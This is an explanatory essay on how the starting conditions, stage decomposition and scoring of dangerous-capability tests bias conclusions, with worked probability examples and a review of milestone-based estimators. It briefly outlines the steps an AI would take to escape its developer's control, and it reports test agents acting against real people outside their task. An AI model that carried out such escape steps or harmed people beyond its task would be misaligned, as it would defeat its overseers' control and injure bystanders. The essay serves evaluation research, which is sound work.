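# How Starting Conditions and Task Decomposition Bias Conclusions about Dangerous AI Capabilities

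## What a capability test assumes before it starts

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or producing a dangerous virus. AI developers run these tests on new models before releasing them, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice at Google DeepMind. The developer picks tasks that stand in for the feared misuse, sets a threshold score and sees how high the model can score. If the model stays below the threshold, the developer argues that it lacks the capability to cause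 the harm and needs no special safeguards.

Severe harm usually takes many steps. The chain is the ordered series of stages that a person or machine must complete for the harm to occur, and a stage is any part of the chain that a tester can run and score separately. In a cyberattack, the stages might be getting into a first computer, stealing passwords, moving to other computers and taking over the whole network. For a biological weapon, they include planning, getting materials, succeeding in the laboratory, producing enough of the weapon and releasing it. An AI system escaping its developer's control would have to copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), find computers to run on, pay for them and stay unnoticed. Failure at any stage prevents the harm unless there is a way around that stage.

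### Why testers seldom run the whole chain

The most realistic test of a dangerous capability would be to use it for real, but the law forbids this. Breaking into a computer without the owner's permission is a crime in most countries, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bars its members from developing biological weapons. Cyber testers therefore build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks, and biology testers use exam questions, written protocols and harmless stand-ins.

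Even a simulation can hurt people. During one cyber evaluation, AISI gave its agents (models connected to tools, which work through many steps on their own) internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

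Cyber tests are now fairly cheap to run. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range so far, the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*; the earlier GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Testing practical work in biology requires people in a laboratory. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two studies. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. The written stage is much cheaper to test, but testing it alone would have given a very different impression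 of how much AI helps.

A small number of runs can also miss rare successes. If a system completes an attack in 3% of runs, a tester who does ten runs has about a 74% chance of seeing no successes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs about a hundred runs. At GPT-6 Astra's pace on Zero Energy, that would take more than 4,000 hours of running time. Testing the stages separately gives a signal much sooner and shows where a system gets stuck.

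### Four choices that move the score

A test's starting conditions are everything the tester supplies or assumes before the model's first action: access, credentials, information, tools, the goal and the state of the environment. These conditions and the scoring rule can make a model appear more or less capable.

The point at which a test starts can inflate or deflate its result. AISI has described its ranges as beginning at initial network access, so the agent never has to break in. This inflates the result for an outside attacker, because it skips a stage that might have ended the attack, but not for an insider, who already has access. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) considers software developers who attack their employer's infrastructure, and it leaves outside reconnaissance off the list of critical skills because these developers already work inside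 the network. Starting too early can deflate the result for skills needed later. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from AISI, reports that this Anthropic model could not complete Cooling Tower, a range about industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure is poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

What the agent is given at the start matters as much. Penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, distinguish white-box tests, where they have the source code and design documents, from black-box tests, where they know nothing about the system's internals and have to probe it. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, place grey-box testing between the two and note that it usually simulates an insider. A password or a network map lets an agent skip a search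 that it might have failed.

Either allowing or withholding internet access can bias a test. If the task is to find a flaw in a piece of software, a model with internet access may look up a published one, as Gekker and colleagues point out, and the tester ends up measuring how well it uses old discoveries instead of whether it can make new ones. Without access, the model lacks something that nearly every real attacker has. In some tests, AISI has allowed open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to match what a capable human attacker could do.

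More help does not always raise a score, either. When Peng and colleagues removed the reference libraries from six automated hacking systems, three improved, one from 42 points to 57. Those three had been pursuing the wrong weaknesses because of material that did not fit the target. The test environment also affects the result. The Last Ones, the AISI range that Mythos Preview attacked, has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes it easier to attack than a well-run company. But AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), and the model was still improving as it approached the cap.

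Whether to state the goal is a less obvious choice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account that defines a capability as something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". The obvious way to make an agent try is to tell it what to do. If the tester doesn't state the goal and nothing happens, the agent may never have tried, and the result would then understate what it can do. But stating the goal also does some of the attacker's work. On Zero Energy, the agents had one narrow objective, to recover the scrambled password of a particular administrator account, so they did not have to decide what was worth attacking. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" cyber rating partly for models that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target "given only a high level desired goal". A more specific instruction makes the test easier.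 And if the worry is that an AI system will act against its operators' wishes, adopting the goal is itself a stage of the chain, and a tester who supplies the goal skips that stage.

Scoring comes last, and a poor scoring method can undo careful work on the rest of the test. Gekker and colleagues observe that pass/fail marking gives a zero to a system that gets 90% of a procedure right and slips at the end. That is too harsh if the concern is that a human accomplice could finish the job. Counting completed steps is too lenient. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, or 69%, but reached the end in only 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, averaged 16 steps and never reached the end.

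Counting a task as solved if the model succeeds once in several tries raises scores further. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests AI systems for security risks, the model solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges at least once, but its average success rate on a suite of end-to-end attack workflows was 59%. Part of that gap comes from difficulty and part from the counting rule. Joining stages is also a separate skill. In a task where Peng and colleagues required agents to combine several vulnerabilities, about 17% of runs completed the full chain. The rest failed because the agent missed a vulnerability or could not combine them.

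Multiplying the success rates for each stage doesn't guarantee a better answer either. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses this method to get an estimate of 0.084 for the takeover of a corporate network, but gets 0.60 from results on The Last Ones, a cyber range. It leaves the sevenfold difference as an open question. Part of the difference may come from the starting point, since only the stage-by-stage estimate includes getting into the network.

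### What a pass or a failure can support

A rule-out claim is that a system cannot yet cause the harm in question, and a rule-in claim is that it can, or that it can materially help someone cause it. Many published results support neither, only a conditional claim about what a system can do given named starting conditions. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a Chinese model, makes a careful conditional claim. As quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself "when directed to do so and given initial network access". This specifies the goal, the starting point and the state of the target. Without those conditions, it would be a much stronger claim that nobody tested.

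Generous starting conditions strengthen a rule-out claim but weaken a rule-in claim. If an agent starts inside the network with passwords and a map and still cannot take it over, it is unlikely to succeed from outside without them. If it does take over the network, the tester may have already done the hard part. Harsh conditions have the opposite effect. Success without such help is strong evidence of capability, but failure may only mean that the agent lacked a tool any real attacker would have brought. Shah and colleagues apply the same reasoning to safeguard tests, proposing extra advantages for the people playing the attacker because a real attacker might put in much more effort.

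Zero Energy shows how a single detail can pull on both kinds of claim. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The agents began without credentials for the target's network, which makes this a fairly harsh test and a good basis for a rule-in claim. But a misconfigured router, Zorz reports, let an agent pass off its connections as coming from inside, and so reach protected services without first taking the outer machines. The start was kinder than AISI had intended. That takes something away from the successes of the two Astra models. If Sol ran on the same set-up, it adds a little weight to Sol's failure. (AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and no human security team was watching the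 network.)

When a model fails a test under generous conditions, ruling out a dangerous capability still requires two further assumptions. The first is that the tester got the best out of the model. The second, set out in *Declare and Justify* (2024), is that the tested task is a necessary step towards the harm. If there is another route that the tester did not think of, failing the task proves little. The paper sees no clear way to justify this second assumption for AI systems acting on their own, which may find routes no human would take. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that tests can establish lower bounds on capability but never upper bounds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the slightly weaker claim that current tests are in general not yet enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

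That seems too strong if taken literally, because it would make every rule-out claim worthless. If a model fails by a wide margin despite having every advantage, that is decent evidence for ruling out the capability over the following months, but a near miss is not.

Failing to rule out a capability is also different from concluding that a model has it. OpenAI first wrote of its then unreleased Astra model that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities* quotes a later statement in which the company said it believed that Astra met the threshold.

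### An agent that is bad at getting in

In a hypothetical example, an agent breaks into company networks on 5% of attempts. The attack then has four more stages, and the agent passes each one 90% of the time if it passed the one before. Once inside, its chance of completing the attack is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. If it has to break in by itself, the chance is 5% of that, or about 3%.

| How the attack begins | Chance of getting in | Chance of passing the other four stages | Chance of completing the attack |
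|---|---|---|---|
| The agent must break in | 5% | 66% | 3% |
| The tester supplies access | 100% | 66% | 66% |
| The attacker buys a login that works four times in five | 80% | 66% | 52% |

The agent and the network are the same in every row. A tester who supplied access could truthfully report a 66% success rate, and a reader who missed that condition would think the agent takes over two of every three companies it attacks. If the tester started the agent outside the network, the reported rate could be 3%, and a reader might conclude that the agent cannot take over a company yet.

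The bottom row is a problem for that second reader because the attacker has paid to skip the agent's worst stage, even though the agent is no better. The 5% no longer applies to this attacker. The price of a login, how often it works, and how much access it gives matter instead. A bought login with fewer rights than the tester's version, or one that the company cancels within hours, would lower the 90% at the next stage, so even the 52% could be too high. But a rule-out claim based on the 3% has failed, because buying access is the sort of alternative route that *Declare and Justify* warns about. CSIS makes the general point that actors rarely start from nothing, since they already have money, tools or access of their own.

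Skilled people can substitute for money. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports an exercise in which human attackers working for the US cybersecurity agency CISA got into both organisations they tried. One of them, a water facility, quickly detected and blocked the attackers, which is a reason to be as suspicious of the invented 90% as of the 5%.

The 3% figure may still be right for an AI system acting alone. To buy a login, it would need money, a willing seller and a way to pay, and obtaining these is a stage with its own success rate. But 3% is small only if the attacker has one particular target. An attacker who would accept any company and can try a hundred of them should expect about three takeovers without buying a login.

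## How the chances of separate stages combine

Multiplying the stage rates was sound in the invented example of the network attack because each rate applied only to attempts that had already passed the earlier stages. Probability theory calls this the chain rule. For three stages:

P(passing 1, 2 and 3) = P(passing 1) × P(passing 2, given 1) × P(passing 3, given 1 and 2)

The rule holds whether or not the events are related, but the conditional chances are hard to find. A tester who runs each stage separately usually measures an unconditional chance instead, such as how often the agent passes stage 3 across all test cases, including those where it would have failed stage 1.

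### What stage rates leave open

Suppose an attack has five stages, and a tester tries an agent at each stage on the same 100 networks. The agent fails each stage on 10 networks, a pass rate of 90%. If it fails on the same 10 networks every time, it can take over the other 90. If it fails on a different 10 at each stage, it can take over only 50. If the failures are independent, meaning that failure at one stage makes failure at another no more or less likely, it can take over about 59, because 0.9⁵ is about 0.59.

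The chance of passing every stage is at most the pass rate of the hardest stage and at least 100% minus the sum of the stages' failure rates, or zero if that is negative.

| Pass rate at each of five stages | Lowest possible for the chain | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 50% | 0% | 3% | 50% |

When each stage succeeds 99% of the time, the way failures overlap hardly affects the overall success rate, but at 80% or 50% it matters so much that we can infer very little about the overall rate from the stage rates alone.

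Failures overlap when they share a cause. Suppose 80 of the 100 networks are badly run and the agent passes every stage on them, but it passes each stage only half the time on the 20 well-run ones. Each stage still has a 90% pass rate overall, but the agent takes over about 81 networks instead of the 59 expected if the stages were independent. If it has passed four stages, it is almost certainly on a badly run network, and its chance of passing the fifth is over 99%. The shared cause can also be in the model. For example, a model that refuses to attack anything will fail every stage.

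Success at one stage can also make success at another less likely. Suppose an agent uses a loud method in half its runs, which always gets in but survives the defenders' response only 20% of the time. In the other half, it uses a quiet method that gets in only 20% of the time but then always survives. Each stage has a 60% pass rate, and multiplying the two gives 36%, but the agent gets through both stages only 20% of the time. Treating stages as independent can therefore make the estimate too high or too low. For a rule-out claim, the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low because a common cause makes success likelier than the product.

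The hardest stage sets a ceiling on the overall chance of success, however the stages are related. An agent that can get into only 5% of networks can't take over more than 5% of them. But as the example of the bought login showed, this ceiling holds only if every route to the harm passes through the hardest stage. If an attacker's main route works on 3% of networks and a second route works on 10%, the attacker succeeds on between 10% and 13%.

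An average over stages is a much worse guide. The agent that is bad at getting in averages 73% across the stages but completes only 3% of attacks. Counting how far each run gets has a similar problem. One agent might finish all five stages in 60% of its runs and none in the rest, while another always passes three stages and never the fourth. Both complete 60% of the stages on average, but the second never completes the attack. When stages come in a fixed order, the chance of finishing also can't exceed the average share of stages completed, because unfinished runs add to that average too.

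### Trying again

Retries raise these figures, and they raise them more when an agent keeps its progress after a failure than when it has to start over. An agent that passes each of five stages half the time, with every attempt independent, finishes a single run 3% of the time. If it can try each stage up to three times and keeps the stages it has passed, its chance of passing any one stage rises to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and its chance of passing all five is 0.875⁵, or 51%. If each failure sends it back to the start and it gets three runs at the whole chain, its chance of finishing is 1 − (31/32)³, or 9%.

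Part of that gap exists because the first agent gets more attempts. It may make up to fifteen, while three runs with restarts average only about six, because most runs end early. But a gap remains even when both agents get fifteen attempts to use as they like. The agent that keeps its progress needs five successes in total and finishes 94% of the time, while the one that restarts needs five in a row and finishes 18% of the time. With no limit, the first would need 10 attempts on average and the second 62.

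*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out the case where success is rare, as part of a theorem on how many failed tests it takes to certify a low risk. With n stages, a small chance p of passing each one and B attempts in all, an agent that restarts after each failure finishes with a probability of about B × pⁿ. An agent that keeps its progress finishes with a probability of about (B × p)ⁿ / n!. With four stages, doubling the attempts doubles the first probability and multiplies the second by sixteen. The model also allows checkpoints, where a failure erases only the progress made since the last one. Many real attacks probably work like this. For example, an intruder thrown off one machine loses that foothold but may keep the passwords it has already copied.

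All of this arithmetic assumes that retries are independent. If an agent has a 5% chance of getting into a network each time it tries, twenty tries give it a 64% chance. If the 5% instead means that one network in twenty has a hole the agent can find, twenty tries on the same network still give it 5%. A hidden common cause can also make passing every stage more likely than the formulas allow. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a single factor that decides whether every attempt in a campaign succeeds. If it is favourable in 10% of campaigns, each of two stages has a 10% pass rate when tested afresh, but the chance of passing both is also 10%, not the 1% that multiplying would give. Their bound therefore requires a limit on the agent's chance at each stage that holds whatever has happened earlier in the campaign, not just on average.

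Data from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents on software tasks, suggest that repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at sets of repeated runs by the same AI on the same task. If the chance of success depended only on the AI and on how long the task takes a person, and every run were independent, about 60% of the sets would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Tasks of the same length may differ in how hard they are for a given AI, which could produce this pattern even if no run influenced another. Before converting an average success rate of 5% per attempt into a 64% chance of at least one success over repeated attempts, a tester should check whether the successes are spread over many tasks or concentrated in a few.

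### A constant chance of failing

Long tasks don't come with an agreed list of stages. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a model that doesn't need one, because every minute of the task counts as a small stage with the same chance of failure. The number of minutes is the time a skilled person would need, since METR measures task length that way.

The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per minute that an agent fails, given that it has not failed yet. If λ is constant and a task of t minutes is divided into n equal slices, the agent survives each slice with a probability of about 1 − λt/n. By the chain rule, it survives all of them with a probability of about (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as the slices get thinner. The chance of success therefore decays exponentially with the length of the task, as radioactive material does with time. The agent's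 half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is ln 2 / λ.

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a half-life of one hour should complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate should be 80% on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks. The predicted length for 80% success is 19 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the noise.

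*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) does the same calculation by number of steps. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would look trivial on a test of single steps, makes the sequence it can complete at those odds ten times longer.

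Both calculations assume that the chance of failure stays the same and that the system never recovers from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then supplying one word per turn and asking for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of the ones they tracked, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the history that the models could see. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every total in the history was wrong. Since agents now generally reason before they act, this cause of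 a rising chance of failure may matter less than it did.

The second assumption fails when a system can check its work. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, that takes over a million moves. With a 1% error rate per move, one would expect a failure after about 100 moves. Their system asked for one move at a time, repeating each request until one answer led the others by a set number of votes, and it finished without a mistake. By the paper's formula, if errors are independent and occur 1% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives roughly a one-in-three chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of four gives about a 99% chance. The method suits this puzzle because the steps are laid out in advance and extra votes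 take only computing time. An intruder who can test a move only by making it on a monitored network risks detection with every test.

The exponential curve has had mixed results on other tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied it to mathematical programming puzzles. The curve fit the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 very closely when the puzzles were sorted by human solving time into four to six groups, but less closely with seven or eight. The estimated half-life was 3.76 hours with five groups and 5.01 hours with eight.

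In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a Weibull curve, e^(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and the hazard is constant if k is 1 but falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for humans. For an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks, changing k from 1 to 0.6 raises the predicted success rate on four-hour tasks from 6% to 20%. It also cuts the length of task the agent can do with 99% reliability from 52 seconds to 3. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% length about twenty times longer, so Ord regards any estimate for 99% reliability as deeply uncertain.

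The falling hazard may also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, rather than from a change within any one task. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of surviving each hour on half of its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, compared with the 25% of two-hour tasks it would complete if every task had the same constant hazard. The second hour looks safer than the first because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks by then, even though the hazard on each task stays constant. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original essay, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce any Weibull curve with k below 1. A mixture of tasks with rising hazards can also produce any of these curves.

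Repeated runs can help tell these apart. With a constant hazard on each task, the chance that two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run completes a two-hour task, which is 41% in the example. With a falling hazard, the single long run would do better because its second hour would be safer than its first. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, the results pointed to a rising hazard. That finding is fragile, since in the newer release it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks whose lengths came from timing people. It also assumes that a two-hour task begins like a one-hour task, which can't be tested with METR's data. If it doesn't, the apparent rise could just mean that difficulty grows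 faster than the time people need.

Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. If the hazard were constant, an agent with a ten-minute half-life would succeed on 87% of 2-minute tasks and 12.5% of 30-minute tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks in this range are almost equally hard for AI. A half-life is still a reasonable summary of how an agent does on tasks near the tested lengths, but predictions of the task lengths at which it would succeed 1% or 99% of the time depend mostly on the choice of curve.

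### The multiple-stage fallacy

When people guess the chance of each stage instead of measuring it, multiplying the guesses tends to make the outcome look too unlikely. Yudkowsky's *the multiple stage fallacy* cites a forecast by the election statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and calculated an overall chance of about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

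Yudkowsky argues that Silver's main mistake was failing to condition the chance of each stage on success in the earlier ones. If Trump had won the first four stages, then Silver had misjudged his appeal, and Trump's chances in the last two were no longer 50%. Even forecasters who know this find it hard to imagine being that surprised and to adjust their estimates enough. They may also treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. A reference article, *multiple stage fallacy*, notes that Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place because Trump already had enough delegates.

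Finally, people are reluctant to assign extreme probabilities. If ten stages each have a 97% chance, the whole has a 74% chance. A forecaster who is uneasy going above 80% and gives each stage that figure will get 11%, and a sceptic can lower the result further by adding stages. Yudkowsky advises against multiplying stage probabilities altogether.

Yudkowsky criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replies that the probability he gave each stage was already conditional on the earlier stages going well, and that no alternative route seemed likely enough to matter. He accepts that a string of surprises is hard to imagine properly, and treats this as a reason not to be too confident in such estimates. But he defends the method, pointing out that businesses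 routinely estimate how many website visitors will buy something by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works better than guessing the total.

Kaufman is right about the mathematics. The chain rule is a theorem, so splitting an event into stages cannot by itself make the answer too low. But his business example works because a company can measure the rate at the payment page using people who reached it. That reason doesn't carry over to cryonics or to Silver's forecast, where the forecaster has to imagine the cases that reach each later stage. Capability tests of separate stages fall in between, because the tester can measure the agent at every stage, but often from a starting position that the tester built and the agent never reached by itself.

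## Testing an agent from prepared states

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method in 2024 to estimate an agent's success rate on a task it almost never completes. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) restated the method and checked it on tasks that agents could sometimes finish.

The tester first divides the task into milestones, stages that the agent must pass in a fixed order. For each milestone after the first, the tester sets up a prepared state, in which the earlier milestones are already complete. DeepMind did this with solutions written by people. A tester can also continue from a run in which the agent passed the earlier milestones itself. The agent then attempts each milestone repeatedly from its prepared state, and the tester multiplies the success rates.

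Suppose an agent passes each of four stages 10% of the time. It completes the whole task once in 10,000 runs on average, so a tester who does 400 full runs has about a 4% chance of seeing at least one success. If the tester instead makes 100 attempts at each stage, the agent will pass each stage about ten times, and multiplying the four pass rates will usually give an estimate within a factor of two of the true success rate. Højmark and colleagues prove that an estimate made this way never has higher variance than one from full runs, provided that every success has to pass through the milestones and that each milestone gets as many attempts as there would be full runs.

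An agent may still fail every attempt at some milestone. Multiplying the observed success rates for each milestone then gives an overall estimate of zero, even if the agent made only a few attempts. DeepMind avoided this by assuming at the outset that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. Under that assumption, ten failures in ten attempts give an average estimate of one in twelve for the success rate at that milestone.

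### Counting an expert's help in bits

For tasks that the agent could not solve even with milestones, DeepMind added a method that measures how much help the agent needs. At each step, the model generates several possible next actions, and the tester ranks them by the probability the model assigned them. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first action that looks likely to make progress, and the run continues from there.

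Picking the i-th action on the list takes log₂(i(i+1)) bits, which is 1 bit for the first action, 2.6 for the second, 3.6 for the third and 6.8 for the tenth. A choice that takes b bits gets a probability of 2⁻ᵇ, which is 1/(i(i+1)) for the i-th action. These probabilities (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1 and are a guess, made before anyone sees the list, about how far down the expert will have to read. The tester multiplies the probabilities of the chosen actions over all the steps. If the expert picks the first action, then the third, then the first again, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2%.

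However, even the first action counts as one bit, so a step that the agent would never get wrong still halves the estimate. Ten such steps cut it to less than 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues argue that a better conversion formula cannot fix this. Adding a trivial step, such as printing "hello world", to the end of an easy task adds a bit but hardly changes the agent's chance of success. With enough of these steps, the easy task has the same number of bits as a hard one, so any formula would give both tasks the same estimate even though their success rates differ.

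In principle, the formula can also overestimate the agent's ability. This happens if the top action on the list is the only useful one and is counted as a 50% chance, but the agent would seldom have chosen it unaided.

### Checking the estimates on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten tasks, several adapted from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. The agents had to run code, use a terminal and solve logic and maths problems. Each task had between two and eight milestones, and they chose tasks where each stage needed the result of the one before, which should suit the milestone method. They did 100 full runs of every task and 100 attempts at every milestone. Each attempt at a milestone after the first started from a randomly chosen run in which the agent had passed the previous milestone. For the expert method, they did three runs per task with 16 possible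 actions at each step.

The full runs were scored in two ways. Strict scoring required the agent to submit the right value at every milestone, in order, as well as the right final answer. Outcome scoring counted only the final answer.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper end of its interval | Full runs, strict scoring | Full runs, outcome scoring | Expert-help estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
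| Modifying a script twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debugging a program | 36% | 45% | 30% | 40% | 5% |
| Marathon pace | 18% | 23% | 20% | 25% | under 0.1% |
| Collatz sequence | 67% | 75% | 72% | 76% | 14% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 32% | 40% | 38% | 48% | 2% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Food sales spreadsheet | 77% | 84% | 73% | 95% | 6% |
| Fibonacci numbers | 25% | 33% | 27% | 29% | 2% |
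| Volume of freon | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

Under strict scoring, nine of the ten success rates fell inside the milestone method's 97.5% confidence intervals. Under outcome scoring, seven of the ten were above the intervals. Two of those seven, marathon pace and the Collatz sequence, missed by less than two percentage points, which is within the noise of 100 runs. The gaps on the scavenger hunt and the freon task are far too large to be noise.

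The milestone estimates were too low because they count only successes that follow the tester's planned stages. An agent may do the stages in another order, skip one, or get an intermediate value wrong and still reach the right answer, but the milestone estimates don't count this as a success. Højmark and colleagues give the example of debugging a large program, where an agent could reasonably start with any of several bugs. An attacker cares only about the outcome, so outcome scoring is the relevant comparison for a dangerous capability.

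The expert method gave estimates below the true rate on every task, with little relation to how hard the task was. On repeated doubling, the agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4% (1/256), which is what the formula gives when an expert accepts the first action eight times in a row.

The models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the success rates don't measure what current agents can do. The finding is about the estimators. A newer model would still be penalized for every easy step, and if it were better at finding its own routes, the gap between the milestone estimate and its true success rate could be wider.

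A more serious limit is that only one of the ten tasks was hard enough to need the milestone method. That task was to modify a script twice, and under strict scoring the agent succeeded once in 100 runs, a rate of 1%. An agent with a true rate of 0.3%, the top of the interval, would succeed at least once in 100 runs about a quarter of the time. The good fit under strict scoring therefore comes almost entirely from tasks easy enough to test by running them from start to finish.

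### What forty failures can rule out

The tests that matter most for ruling out a dangerous capability often record only failures. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call such a record a clean sheet, and ask what evaluators can certify from it about an agent that will make many attempts in real use. Their two formulas for rare successes imply that the answer depends heavily on whether the agent has to restart after a failure or keeps its progress.

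Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to DeepMind's own results. On "Implement paper", a four-milestone task from a set of self-replication tests, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided attempts at every milestone. DeepMind reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in a single run. Yanambaka Venkata's team works out how many runs an agent could make before its overall chance of finishing might exceed 1%.

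The first step is to find how capable an agent could be and still fail forty times. If it passes each stage with probability p, it fails all forty attempts with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. That probability falls to 2.5% when p is 8.8%, so a tester who wants 97.5% confidence has to allow for a value of p that high.

Such an agent passes four stages in a row about once in 16,600 tries. If a failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and in B attempts there are B − 3 places where that streak could begin. Its chance of finishing is therefore at most (B − 3)/16,600, which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. A computer search that also covered agents with unequal chances at the four stages raised the limit to 185. (An attempt here means one try at one stage, not a run at the whole task.)

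If the agent keeps its progress, it needs four successes anywhere among its attempts. Its chance of getting them rises above 1% at the eleventh attempt, so the same forty failures can establish a chance below 1% for only 10 attempts.

More testing helps much less when an agent keeps its progress after a failure. With twenty failures at each stage instead of ten, the simple bound for an agent that restarts rises from 169 attempts to 2,427, while the limit for an agent that keeps its progress rises from 10 to 19. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-stage task, a tester would need about 1,200 failures if the agent restarts and about 16 million if it keeps its progress.

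Ten attempts is very few for an agent that can work for hours, so on a task where progress lasts, DeepMind's forty failures rule out almost nothing. The figure of 185 is only somewhat more useful, and it is valid only if every failure wipes out all the agent's progress. Checkpoints also affect where to test, because failures add hardly any assurance in a stretch between checkpoints that the agent would almost certainly get through given all its attempts. When the risk limit is low, it is most efficient to divide the tests evenly among the stages in the stretches that would still be hard with that many attempts.

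### The assumption that the tests cannot check

These certificates hold only if the agent cannot skip a stage or find another route. They also require what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the agent's chance of passing a stage in real use, whatever has happened earlier, is no higher than its chance from the tester's prepared state. This assumption could fail if the agent learns from earlier attempts, if one hidden factor decides many attempts at once, or if the prepared state was harder to work from than the real one.

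More tests of the same kind, however many, would not reveal this. They would estimate the agent's success rate from prepared states more precisely, but the assumption concerns how that rate compares with the rate from states the agent reaches by itself, and the tests include none of those. Such states are hard to collect for the same reason the tester used prepared ones. Neither Gemini model passed the first milestone in ten unaided attempts, so those attempts produced no self-reached starting point for the second.

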